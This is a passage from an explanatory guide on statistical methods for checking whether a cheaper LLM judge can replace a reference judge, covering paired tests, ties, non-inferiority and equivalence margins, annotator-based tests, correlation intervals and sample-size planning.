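Three other tests are common for paired differences. The *sign test* is the coin calculation from the first section and uses only the direction of each difference. The *paired t-test* divides the mean difference by its standard error and assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. The *permutation test of the mean*, familiar from the comparison of Brier scores, differs from the signed-rank test only in using the actual sizes instead of ranks. For "the alternative judge is better", they give:

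| Test | What it uses | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Sign test | Signs | 0.38 |
| Signed-rank test | Signs and ranks of sizes | 0.16 |
| Permutation test of the mean | Signs and sizes | 0.17 |
| Paired t-test | Signs and sizes | 0.15 |

The sign test's p-value is much higher because it gives A, where the judges hardly differ, as much weight as D. If the differences are normally distributed, the sign test needs about 50% more items to match the signed-rank test, but it doesn't assume that the differences are symmetric.

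The University of Minnesota notes compare the tests by their *breakdown point*, the share of the data that can be wildly wrong before the estimate becomes meaningless. It is 0 for the t-test, 0.293 for the signed-rank test and 0.5 for the sign test. A higher breakdown point means more resistance to outliers, which is useful if extreme differences are likely to be mistakes, such as wrongly recorded outcomes, but a drawback if they are real failures that the team has to deal with.

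An extreme difference doesn't necessarily make the t-test's p-value smaller. If the alternative judge had given D a probability of 0 instead of 0.40, its lead in Brier score would have grown from 0.042 to 0.058, but none of the four p-values would have changed noticeably. D's difference already had the highest rank in the signed-rank test, and the t-test's standard error would have grown almost in proportion to the mean difference.

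The permutation test of the mean is usually the best choice for a claim about Brier scores, because a Brier score is itself a mean. The test's null hypothesis is still that the judges are interchangeable, so a confidence interval for the mean should accompany it. The signed-rank test suits claims about a general tendency. Running all four tests and reporting the lowest p-value is no better than choosing the direction after seeing the results.

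### Zeros and ties

Judges with coarse scales often give an item the same score, so the difference is zero. If both judges had used only "high", "medium" and "low" in the example, their labels would have differed on three of the ten answers, too few for any result to be significant.

Wilcoxon recommended dropping zero differences before ranking. In 1959, John Pratt showed that this can produce absurd results. Suppose two judges rate thirteen answers, and the alternative judge's ratings minus the reference judge's are 0, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 17 and -18. Under Wilcoxon's rule, the p-value for "the alternative judge rates higher" is 0.017. Lowering every difference by half a point should weaken the evidence for that claim, but the p-value falls to 0.013, because the former zero is now a small negative difference and raises every other rank by one.

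Pratt solved this by ranking the zeros with the other differences and then leaving their ranks out of the sums. This gives a p-value of 0.012 for the original ratings, so lowering them raises the p-value, as it should. SciPy uses Wilcoxon's rule by default and offers Pratt's as an option. *On methods of handling ties in the wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) compares the two rules' efficiency in large samples and finds that each is better in some situations.

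Under both rules, the zeros add nothing to the rank sums, even though they are evidence that the judges agree. According to the University of Minnesota notes, the practice is acceptable for this test but "still seems like cheating". If two judges agreed exactly on 990 of 1,000 items and the alternative judge scored the other ten lower, the p-value would be about 0.001. A report of the p-value should therefore include the number of zeros.

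Zero differences are especially common when one judge compares two conditions. In Landesberg's study, one judge's coarse scores tied in 67% of pairwise response comparisons. A signed-rank test on such data would use only a third of the pairs.

Nonzero differences can also be equal in size. They then share the average of their ranks, and the researcher has to recount the sign patterns with those ranks. Using the standard table instead usually causes only a small error. In one of the Minnesota examples, with 12 differences, the table gives a p-value of 0.039 instead of the exact 0.033. According to R Documentation, R now computes exact p-values for samples of fewer than 50, even with ties. When there are ties or zeros, SciPy by default tries every sign pattern for up to 13 differences and uses a bell-curve approximation for larger samples.

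Floating-point error can break ties between differences that should be equal. Five of the raw probability differences in the example are 0.05 in size, but a computer calculates 0.90 − 0.95 as -0.04999999999999993, and its results for the other four don't all match in size. In a four-pair example in the SciPy manual, this error changes the p-value from 0.50 to 0.56. Rounding the differences before running the test prevents the problem.

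### Yes-or-no verdicts

When both judges return only pass or fail, every difference is 0, +1 or -1. Once the zeros are dropped, the remaining differences all have the same size and share one rank, so the signed-rank test reduces to the sign test on the items where the judges disagree. This is also called *McNemar's test*, and it is a standard way to compare paired yes-or-no results.

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, provide a large example. They tested seven AI models on tasks from researchers' real projects and checked the work against lists of pass-or-fail requirements. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash both judged the same work, which gave 9,874 paired verdicts:

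| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: pass | 8,043 | 67 |
| DeepSeek: fail | 648 | 1,116 |

The judges agreed on 93% of the verdicts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72. Of the 715 disagreements, 648 were cases that DeepSeek marked as fails and Qwen marked as passes. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would be practically impossible.

The verdicts aren't independent, since they come from 657 matched pairs of scorings with about 15 verdicts each, and one misreading can affect several requirements. An exact p-value would have to account for this. But the direction is hardly in doubt, because even with only a tenth as many disagreements, 65 of 71 going one way would give a p-value below one in a trillion.

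Despite this difference in strictness, the two judges ranked the seven models almost identically, with a Spearman correlation of 0.96 on the 20 tasks that Lin and colleagues used for this comparison. With seven models and no ties, this means one pair of adjacent models swapped places. A more lenient judge raises every model's pass rate, and if it raises them all by similar amounts, their order stays the same.

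Someone could use either judge to report which model is best, but the choice affects the reported share of requirements met, which is 82% with DeepSeek and 88% with Qwen on the paired verdicts. Without human labels, the data can't show whether DeepSeek is too harsh or Qwen too lenient.

### When a finding repeats

Testing whether a finding repeats is often the most useful of the three uses because it addresses the researcher's actual conclusion. But a significant result in the same direction doesn't mean the effect is the same size. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a person and an AI judge rated 20 pairs of code samples. Each pair contained the raw output of a program that reconstructs source code and a version refined by a language model. Both raters preferred the refined version in 18 to 20 of the pairs (sign test, p ≤ 0.0002).

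The AI judge's average gap between the versions was 2.8 times as large as the person's. A signed-rank test can't detect this kind of disagreement, because multiplying every difference by 2.8 leaves the ranks and signs unchanged. The paper rightly recommends checking judges on the size of an effect as well as on ranking. The 2.8 figure is rough because it relies on one person, who gave the same rating only 25% of the time when rating four of the pairs again.

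The value of a repeated finding also depends on the judges involved. Han and Kim fixed their hypotheses, test directions and analysis code before collecting the main results. One hypothesis was that a judge's conclusion about which of two systems is better would match human votes more often when a judge from another company agreed. They tested it on 23 pairs of systems with a clear winner in the human votes. On average, 90% of the repeated conclusions matched the human votes, compared with 80% of those from a single judge (one-sided p = 0.002).

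The improvement came entirely from one weak judge, GPT-6 Luna, which reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on only seven. Requiring Claude Haiku 4.5 to agree raised this to seven out of eight, but left the other 15 pairs without a conclusion. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched the human votes on the same 22 pairs and made the same mistake on the last one, so combining them didn't improve accuracy. A researcher without human votes couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

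Some findings hold under two judges even when the judges agree poorly on individual items. Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, studied controllers that decide whether a language model should help with a request, ask for clarification or refuse. They compared the best possible controller that sees the full situation with the best one that sees only the safety policy and two on/off signals from inside the model. Two AI judges, Mistral and Qwen, scored 5,040 responses from the model Phi, and their scores had a rank correlation of only 0.36. With either judge's scores, the controller with the limited view did worse, and the lower confidence bound on its disadvantage was above zero.

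This is weaker support than it seems, because the disadvantage can't be negative: a fully informed controller can always ignore the extra information. Even a judge that scored at random would almost certainly show a disadvantage, since the fully informed controller could pick whichever response happened to score best in each situation. Li and Shen note that their confidence bounds don't account for errors in the scores themselves.

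The size of the gap is a harder test, and it did change with the source of the scores. For another model, SmolLM2, the gaps on 96 new situations were about 0.04 to 0.05 with Mistral's scores and 0.11 to 0.12 with human ratings. Part of that difference may be noise, because people rated only one response for each choice, while Mistral's scores are averages over five responses.

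## Can a test show that the alternative judge is good enough?

A team that wants to switch to a cheaper judge usually hopes to find no difference between the judges. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers and computer scientists, warns that a large p-value doesn't show that there is no difference, because too little data can also produce one. If a large p-value were read as equality, a worse judge would be more likely to pass in a smaller study. For example, if a researcher scored only five answers and the alternative judge did worse on all five, the two-sided signed-rank test would still give p = 0.06, which is not significant.

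A significant correlation shows only that the judges' scores are related, and with 1,000 items even a correlation of 0.07 would be significant. A team that needs a correlation of at least 0.8 has to test against 0.8, for instance by checking that the whole confidence interval lies above it.

### Turning the null hypothesis round

A researcher can use a *non-inferiority test* to show that the alternative judge is good enough. The team first chooses a *non-inferiority margin*, m, which is the largest loss of quality it will accept. For Brier scores, let Δ be the alternative judge's true average squared error minus the reference judge's. The null hypothesis is Δ ≥ m, meaning that the alternative judge is worse by at least the margin. Rejecting it is evidence that any loss is smaller than m. A shortage of data counts against the alternative judge, because a wide confidence interval for Δ will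 usually extend beyond m.

An *equivalence test* must also rule out that the alternative judge is better by m or more, so its null hypothesis is |Δ| ≥ m. Researchers usually run two one-sided tests, one against each limit, and claim equivalence only if both null hypotheses are rejected. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies entirely between -m and m.

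In the example, the mean difference in squared error is -0.042, with a 95% interval from -0.126 to 0.043 based on the t-distribution. The interval lies below a margin of 0.05 but extends past a margin of 0.02. The signed-rank test leads to the same two verdicts. The researcher subtracts the margin from each of the ten differences, ranks the results by size and tests whether they tend to be negative:

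| Margin | Sum of positive ranks | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 13 | 82/1024 = 0.080 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 43/1024 = 0.042 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10/1024 = 0.010 |

The pass at 0.05 is fragile. If the verification had missed an error in answer D, the interval for the mean would run from -0.059 to 0.095 and the signed-rank p-value would be 0.12, so the alternative judge would fail by both methods.

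The result in the middle row depends on the significance level. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of classifier-like models, tests non-inferiority at a one-sided level of 0.025, which corresponds to a 95% interval. Other researchers use 0.05. With a margin of 0.03, the alternative judge passes at 0.05 and fails at 0.025, so both the level and the margin have to be fixed in advance.

At a margin of 0.05, the alternative judge is non-inferior to the reference judge but not equivalent to it. The 90% interval for the mean runs from -0.110 to 0.027, so the alternative judge could be better by more than 0.05.

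### Justifying the margin

Medical researchers have long had to state their margins before a trial. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own margin with the one in CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. CAP-IT's margin was 8 percentage points. The difference in the main outcome was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from -3.8 to 3.9. The whole interval was well within the margin, so the treatment passed.

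The engineering guide recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, because a round number is harder to defend. For judges, the noise could again be measured as the difference between two runs of the reference judge on the same items.

If the reference judge's probabilities were exactly right, an alternative judge could be off by 0.22 on every answer and still be within a margin of 0.05 in Brier score. In the example, the reference judge's Brier score is 0.16 and an uninformative judge would score 0.25, so a loss of 0.05 would remove more than half of the reference judge's advantage. A loss of 0.02 would remove about a quarter. A margin of 0.05 is hard to defend here, and passing at that margin is only weak evidence that the alternative judge is good enough.

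At the 5% level, the alternative judge passes the signed-rank test with any margin of 0.028 or more and fails with any margin of 0.027 or less. Someone who had already seen the data could therefore choose the result by choosing the margin, and could make either number sound reasonable.

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers can rarely justify an exact margin and should instead report the smallest one their data support, which is about 0.028 here. Critics have objected that an identical repeat of the study would support equivalence at that margin only half the time. Koobs and Koning reply that decision makers need a bound on the possible loss, which the margin provides with 95% confidence. The ordinary guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the confidence level in advance, but Koobs and Koning also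 develop a method that allows it to be chosen later.

Zhang and Yang report the smallest supported margins for their study of judge versions, but call them "exclusion bounds" and don't claim equivalence. One of their comparisons, with a sample of 20, found a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, but the data could exclude only differences of 0.26 or more. They treat a bound of 0.43 in another comparison as inconclusive. Any write-up should include the smallest supported margin so that readers can compare it with their own tolerance. A team that must make a yes-or-no decision still has to commit to a margin first.

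### The alternative annotator test

When the reference is a group of people, they disagree with one another, and expecting a judge to match them all makes no sense. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask whether the model represents the group as well as one of its own members does. Their test needs at least three people who have labelled the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them:

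1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who agree with the model and the share who agree with the person left out. For numerical ratings, use the distance from the others' ratings.
2. Count the item as a win for whichever has the higher share, or for both if they are equal. The model's proportion of wins is ρf and the person's is ρh.
3. Test the null hypothesis that ρf ≤ ρh - ε, where ε is the margin. The usual test is a paired t-test on the item-by-item differences. With fewer than 30 items, a test such as the signed-rank test replaces it.
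4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the p-values for multiple testing.
5. Calculate the *winning rate*, the share of annotators for whom the corrected test rejects the null hypothesis. The model passes if the rate is at least 0.5.

Suppose three people label an answer "faulty", "faulty" and "sound", and the model labels it "faulty". If we leave out the third person, the model's label matches both remaining labels and the third person's matches neither, so the model wins. If we leave out the first person, the model's label and that person's label each match one of the remaining two, so both get a win.

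The correction is the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of rejections that are false, even when the tests depend on each other, as they do here. With three annotators and a 5% limit, the thresholds for the smallest, middle and largest p-values are 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The researcher finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then rejects the null hypotheses for that p-value and all smaller ones. To pass, a model has to beat at least two of the three annotators.

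Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because a model saves more when it replaces more expensive people. The choice matters a great deal, since in their experiments nearly every model failed with ε below 0.05 and nearly every model passed with ε above 0.3. Savings can justify some loss of quality, but that loss can still do harm. Calderon and colleagues also list the consequences of annotation mistakes as a consideration, and in a safety evaluation these should weigh more than the annotators' pay.

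The signed-rank option for small samples can pass a model that should fail. Suppose the model ties with the left-out person on 26 of 29 items and loses on the other three. The gap between ρh and ρf is 3/29, or 0.103, which is larger than a margin of 0.1, so the model should fail. But subtracting the margin turns the 26 ties into small differences in the model's favour, and the signed-rank test gives a p-value below 0.001. The test assumes that the differences are symmetric, and these are far from it. Labelling more items, which the authors also recommend, is safer than using the signed-rank test.

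The test is also weak when labels are unbalanced. In one dataset of summaries, people gave 89% of the items the top score for consistency. Mistral, a small open model, gave the top score about as often and passed. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always gave the top score would pass too. They propose giving more weight to items with rare labels, which is essential for a judge that looks for rare faults.

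### Mixed panels

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to label all or many of the items. In large projects each person often labels only a few, and many datasets don't record who labelled what. Omar, Dror and colleagues developed *AltRA-Test* for these cases. Each item needs at least three human labels, but they can come from anyone.

The test compares panels of human labels with panels in which the model supplies one label. In each round of a bootstrap, the researcher resamples the items and picks three human labels for each to form the human panel. The researcher then replaces one of the three labels at random with the model's label to form the mixed panel, and calculates the agreement within each panel. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

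The margin is a tenth of the human disagreement, 0.1 × (1 - human agreement). If people agree at 0.60, the mixed panel's agreement may be up to 0.04 lower, and if they agree at 0.90, only 0.01 lower. In every round, the researcher subtracts the human panel's agreement from the mixed panel's and adds the margin. The model passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the rounds. The margin shrinks for larger panels because one label has less influence.

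The factor of 0.1 comes from simulations in which the researchers knew whether the model was more accurate than the people. With 200 items, 98% of the more accurate models passed and fewer than 5% of the less accurate ones did. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate models passed.

Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks for step-by-step reasoning, the judge passed in 71 of the 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With each judge's best prompt, the number rose to 95, although picking the best of up to five prompts also gives a judge more chances to pass by luck. The task mattered more than the model, as every judge passed on restaurant ratings and none passed on the persuasiveness of arguments. Judges that passed with 300 items needed only about 115 of them on average to pass.

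One image dataset had known correct labels, which made it possible to check the test itself. People were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test can pick out accurate judges, at least for a task that people mostly get right.

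The test cannot detect errors that the model shares with the people. It also becomes too easy to pass when people hardly agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

### Why equivalence is often the wrong question

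*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also compares human panels with panels that include the model, but it tests for equivalence. Its margin is the natural variation among the human annotators multiplied by a factor such as 0.5 or 0.8. To pass, the model must not change the panel's agreement by more than the margin in either direction.

*AltRA-Test* objects that such a test can reject a model for being better than the people it would replace. In the simulations, the pass rate of the more accurate models fell from 98.4% to 3.0% when the second limit was added and the factor stayed at 0.1. A failure is also hard to interpret, since the model could be better or worse than the people.

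Equivalence is still the right requirement when the scores themselves must stay comparable. If a team changes judges halfway through a study, the second half shouldn't look safer just because the new judge gives lower probabilities, however accurate they are. The test here should use the judges' raw probabilities. In the example, the mean difference is -0.025 with a 90% interval from -0.116 to 0.066, so the data can't establish equivalence even at a margin of 0.10.

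### When the reference is a single model

Both annotator tests use the disagreement between people to set how much disagreement to allow the model. With a single reference judge, there is no annotator to leave out and no human disagreement from which to calculate a margin.

Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test for a single trusted expert, which tests whether the model agrees with the expert more closely than non-experts do. A researcher could put the reference judge in the expert's place and compare the alternative judge with other affordable judges. But they warn that a model can pass simply because the non-experts are weak, and an alternative judge could likewise pass because the competing judges are weak. Using a panel of several reference models would address this problem, but an alternative judge could then pass by repeating errors the models share.

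As with Brier scores, using the reference judge's verdicts in place of outcomes measures how closely the alternative judge matches the reference judge, not how accurate it is. This can reverse the result. In the example, the mean difference in squared error becomes +0.028, with a 95% interval that extends to 0.10, so the alternative judge fails at a margin of 0.05. To show that the alternative judge is accurate enough, the researcher needs outcomes or trustworthy human labels for at least a sample of the items.

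### Different, at parity or inconclusive

A single comparison can test both whether two judges differ and whether the difference is small enough to ignore. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) treats these as separate questions when comparing LLM judges with *decision models*, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. It compares its main decision model, Jev from the company TypeSafe, with three inexpensive LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) on nine sets of items with human labels. Even these LLM judges cost 29 to 325 times as much as Jev.

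Two judges counted as *separated* if the 95% interval for their difference in accuracy excluded zero, and at *parity* if the 90% interval lay within 5 percentage points of zero. The rest were *inconclusive*. Of the 27 comparisons, eight were separated (four in each direction), eight were at parity and 11 were inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would have labelled all 19 parity and inconclusive comparisons "no significant difference", although in the 11 inconclusive ones the data couldn't rule out a gap of 5 points or more.

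Four of their comparisons show how the verdicts arise. A positive difference means the other judge was more accurate than Jev. The last one compares two ways of putting the question to Jev.

| Items | Compared with Jev | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Smallest supported margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 chemistry answers | Gemini | -4.9 | -7.5 to -2.3 | 7.0 | Separated |
| 258 learners' essays | Luna | +0.6 | -0.8 to +2.1 | 1.8 | Parity |
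| 25 dialogues | Luna | -0.4 | -7.0 to +6.8 | 6.1 | Inconclusive |
| 258 learners' essays | Jev, asked for a score | +1.9 | +0.9 to +2.9 | 2.8 | Separated and at parity |

Luna's accuracy was slightly closer to Jev's on the dialogues than on the essays, but 25 dialogues are too few to show that the true difference is small. In the last row, the difference is clearly real but too small to matter.

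Rao and Callison-Burch say they chose the 5-point margin after seeing the data, and they report the smallest margin at which each comparison would count as equivalent. At 7.5 points, 21 of the 27 comparisons would count as equivalent, compared with eight at 5 points. Three of the 21 would also be separated.

For a team thinking of replacing an LLM judge with Jev, parity is stricter than necessary, because Jev would also fail to meet it by being much better. The 95% intervals rule out a loss of 5 points or more in 15 of the 27 comparisons, nearly twice as many as reached parity. The 15 include all three comparisons on the chemistry answers, where Jev was significantly more accurate than two of the judges.

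A fixed margin is also a larger share of a judge's correct ratings when its accuracy is low. On the learners' essays, Jev matched the human rating 13% of the time and Luna 14%. They were at parity, but both were poor judges of these essays. If Jev's accuracy had fallen by 5 percentage points, it would have lost more than a third of its correct ratings.

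## What can ten, forty or several hundred items show?

Rao and Callison-Burch could conclude parity from 258 essays but not from 25 dialogues, although the observed differences in accuracy were about equally small. The number of items a team needs depends on which check it runs and how small a difference it cares about.

### Intervals for a Spearman correlation

The usual confidence interval for a correlation relies on the *Fisher transformation*, which stretches the scale near 1 and -1 so that the estimation error roughly follows a bell curve. With r for the observed correlation and n for the number of items, the researcher computes

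z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)), with standard error √((1 + r²/2)/(n - 3))

The limits are z plus and minus 1.96 standard errors, which the researcher converts back with r = (e²ᶻ - 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1). This standard error is specific to Spearman correlation and comes from Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*. For an observed correlation of 0.8 on 40 items, z is 1.099 and its standard error is 0.189. The limits are therefore 0.728 and 1.469, or 0.62 and 0.90 as correlations. For other numbers of items:

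| Items | 95% interval around an observed 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 40 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
| 400 | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The two judges had a correlation of 0.855 on the ten answers in the example, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.97. They could therefore order answers of this kind almost identically or agree only loosely.

With ten items, even this wide interval is rough. Bonett and Wright's simulations started at 20 items, where their 95% intervals contained the true correlation 94.0% to 95.8% of the time. They simulated smooth, bell-shaped scores without ties, which few AI judges produce. However, Evans, who maintains an online calculator for these intervals, describes their coverage as poor below 25 items or for correlations above 0.9.

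Bonett and Wright also calculated how many items an interval of a given width requires. Around a correlation of 0.8, an interval 0.2 wide requires 72 items and one 0.1 wide requires 269. Lower correlations require more items for the same width, and an interval 0.2 wide around 0.5 requires 246.

Published checks are often much smaller than this. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and three AI judges graded the same 15 answers to a Thai bar exam. The Spearman correlation was 0.34 for one pair of examiners and 0.68 for another. The formula above gives intervals of -0.22 to 0.73 and 0.20 to 0.90, so we can learn little from these figures about which examiners really agree. A few answers can also determine the result. Across all 15 answers, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 2.1 times as high among the AI judges as among the examiners.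 Without three contested answers, the two figures were nearly the same, at 0.79 and 0.73.

Easy items can make agreement in a small check look stronger than it is. *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic evaluator with two experts on 30 engineering simulations built by an AI system. The correlation was 0.94, with an interval of about 0.86 to 0.98. But the evaluator had given 12 of the simulations a score of zero. On the other 18, the correlation was 0.88, with an interval of about 0.65 to 0.96.

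### Forty transcripts and eleven judges

Bloom is an open source tool from Anthropic that measures how often an AI model shows a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy. It generates scenarios, runs the model through them and has a judge score each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. To test 11 models as judges, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand, spanning 12 behaviours, and compared the labels with the models' scores. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation with the human labels, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

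With 40 transcripts, the intervals are about 0.72 to 0.93 for Opus and 0.54 to 0.87 for Sonnet. Opus is clearly a useful judge of such transcripts, but its true correlation could be as low as Sonnet's observed one. Gupta and colleagues also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, as with Bland and Altman's breathing meters. A Bloom user whose transcripts are mostly harmless will probably get a lower correlation.

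Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so the correlation isn't quite what its users need, and Gupta and colleagues cared most about the extremes. They sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus and the human labels agreed most consistently in the low and high groups. They also looked at the few transcripts that one rated low and the other high, and found no systematic error. That is reassuring, but with 40 transcripts in three groups, a systematic error would have to be common to show up.

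Gupta and colleagues note that, during development, they refined the judge's prompts in response to failures of these same two models, which probably helped both in the ranking. They labelled the 40 transcripts only after the prompts were final, so the tuning didn't use the test data. The 0.86 is therefore relevant to anyone who runs Opus with Bloom's prompts, but it is weaker evidence that Opus is a better judge than, say, GPT-5, for which nobody had tuned the prompts.

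In a separate experiment, each judge scored the same transcripts five times. The Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed their scores. GPT-5's scores varied a lot, especially without extended reasoning and on transcripts with higher average scores. Such random variation lowers a judge's correlation with any reference, so averaging several runs would probably raise GPT-5's correlation, but it would change little for the Claude models.

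### Comparing two judges with one reference

Although the intervals for Opus and Sonnet overlap, the difference between the two judges can be more certain than the overlap suggests. Each interval describes one judge alone, but both judges scored the same 40 transcripts against the same human labels. A few odd labels would have lowered both correlations, and this shared error largely cancels out of the difference.

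*Williams's test* takes the sharing into account. It needs the correlation of each judge with the reference, r₁ and r₂, and also the correlation between the two judges, r₁₂:

t = (r₁ - r₂) × √[(n - 3)(1 + r₁₂) / (2R + m²(1 - r₁₂)³(n - 3)/(n - 1))]

Here m is the average of r₁ and r₂, and R is 1 - r₁² - r₂² - r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. The researcher compares t to Student's t-distribution with n - 3 degrees of freedom.

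Gupta and colleagues report that Opus and Sonnet agreed with each other more than any other two judges did, but give no number. The result depends heavily on it:

| Correlation between Opus and Sonnet | t | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.65 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 1.79 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 2.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 0.006 |

If each judge had scored its own set of 40 transcripts, the p-value would have been about 0.23. Researchers who compare judges with the same reference should therefore report the correlation between the judges or, better, release the scores.

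García-Pérez (2024), in *Are alternative variables in a set differently associated with a target variable?*, simulated ten tests of that question with samples of 20 to 200. Five had acceptable false positive rates when the data followed a bell curve, including Williams's test, which was the most accurate, and the similar Steiger's test. All five lost accuracy with some other distributions, severely so with strongly skewed data. Ranking the scores first, as Spearman correlation does, removes extreme values, but these tests were designed for Pearson correlation and are only approximate for ranks.

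García-Pérez also warns against the common shortcut of testing each correlation against zero and concluding that the two differ if only one is significant. In a study of 73 programming students, grades correlated significantly with the relative length of two fingers on the right hand (-0.22) but not on the left (-0.13). But Williams's test on the difference gives p = 0.46. Diedenhofen and Musch's (2015) free software, *cocor*, runs all ten tests and computes a confidence interval for the difference. It also has a web page for people who don't write code.

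Machine translation researchers have long compared automatic metrics with human scores in this way. According to *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019), a metric wins the field's annual competition if no other metric significantly outperforms it. In 2017, nine metrics shared first place for translation from Chinese to English. A ranking of 11 judges on 40 transcripts would probably also have several judges tied, though perhaps not for first place.

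In a *paired bootstrap*, which needs no formula, the researcher resamples whole transcripts, each with its human score and both judges' scores, and computes the difference between the two correlations in every round. In a permutation test, the researcher swaps the two judges' ranks on randomly chosen transcripts and counts how often the resulting difference is as large as the observed one. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) reports simulations in which a permutation test detected real differences more often than Williams's test or the paired bootstrap.

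Even several hundred items may not settle a comparison between judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) covers judges for an AI dental hygiene coach. It uses a paired bootstrap on 378 to 400 responses per measure to test whether small, locally run judges agree with two hosted judges as well as the hosted judges agree with each other. For Qwen3.8-27B, agreement was lower than between the hosted judges in four of 26 comparisons and higher in six. The data were inconclusive in the other 16.

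### The smallest possible p-value

In small samples, the signed-rank test cannot produce very small p-values. With n differences there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of signs, and the most extreme is the one in which every difference points the same way, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/2ⁿ. With four items this is 1/16, or 0.0625, so the test can never be significant at 0.05, however much better one judge is. With five items the minimum is 0.031. The permutation test of the mean has the same limit. Jaccard overlap is also coarse, with only four possible values for a top three.

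Testing many judges raises the number of items needed. If a researcher tests 11 judges at a threshold of 0.05 each, the chance of at least one false positive is much higher than 5%. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/11, or about 0.0045. The smallest possible p-value with seven items is 0.0078, so the researcher needs at least eight items, which lower the minimum to 0.0039.

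Eight items is a bare minimum, because all eight differences must have the same sign. If a judge is truly closer to the outcome on 80% of items, it will be closer on all eight only 17% of the time.

Zero differences (ties) don't count towards n. If 67% of pairs tie, as in Landesberg's study, a researcher would need about 24 pairs to expect eight usable differences.

### Planning a comparison of Brier scores

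A test's *power* is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level on paired differences, the number of items required is approximately

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × s/δ)²

where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and δ is the true gap the researcher wants to be able to detect. The number 1.645 comes from the significance level and 0.842 from the power. In the ten-answer example, s is 0.118, which gives:

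| True gap in Brier score | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 35 |
| 0.02 | 216 |
| 0.01 | 861 |

Ten items are enough to detect only a Brier score gap of about 0.09 or larger, which is more than half of the reference judge's score of 0.16. A non-inferiority test needs about 216 items to rule out a loss of 0.02 if the two judges are equally accurate.

Pairing the judges' scores on the same items greatly reduces the number of items needed. If each judge scored a separate set, detecting a gap of 0.02 would take about 1,000 items per judge.

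The weak point of any such plan is s, which the researcher has to estimate before collecting the data. Leaving out answer D cuts s from 0.118 to 0.065 and the required number of items from 216 to about 65. Ten items are too few to show how often answers like D occur, and a team that plans for 65 may get an inconclusive result. It is safer to estimate s from a pilot of several dozen items and plan for a somewhat larger value.

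### Standard intervals in small evaluations

Most error bars in AI evaluations extend 1.96 standard errors above and below an average. They rely on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should not use these error bars with fewer than a few hundred items.

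The study simulated yes-or-no results, such as whether an answer is correct. It drew 100 values for a model's true accuracy, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and generated 200 datasets for each value at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 datasets in all. It then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, standard 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, so they missed it one and a half times as often as they should. Coverage was worse in smaller samples, and bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95%.

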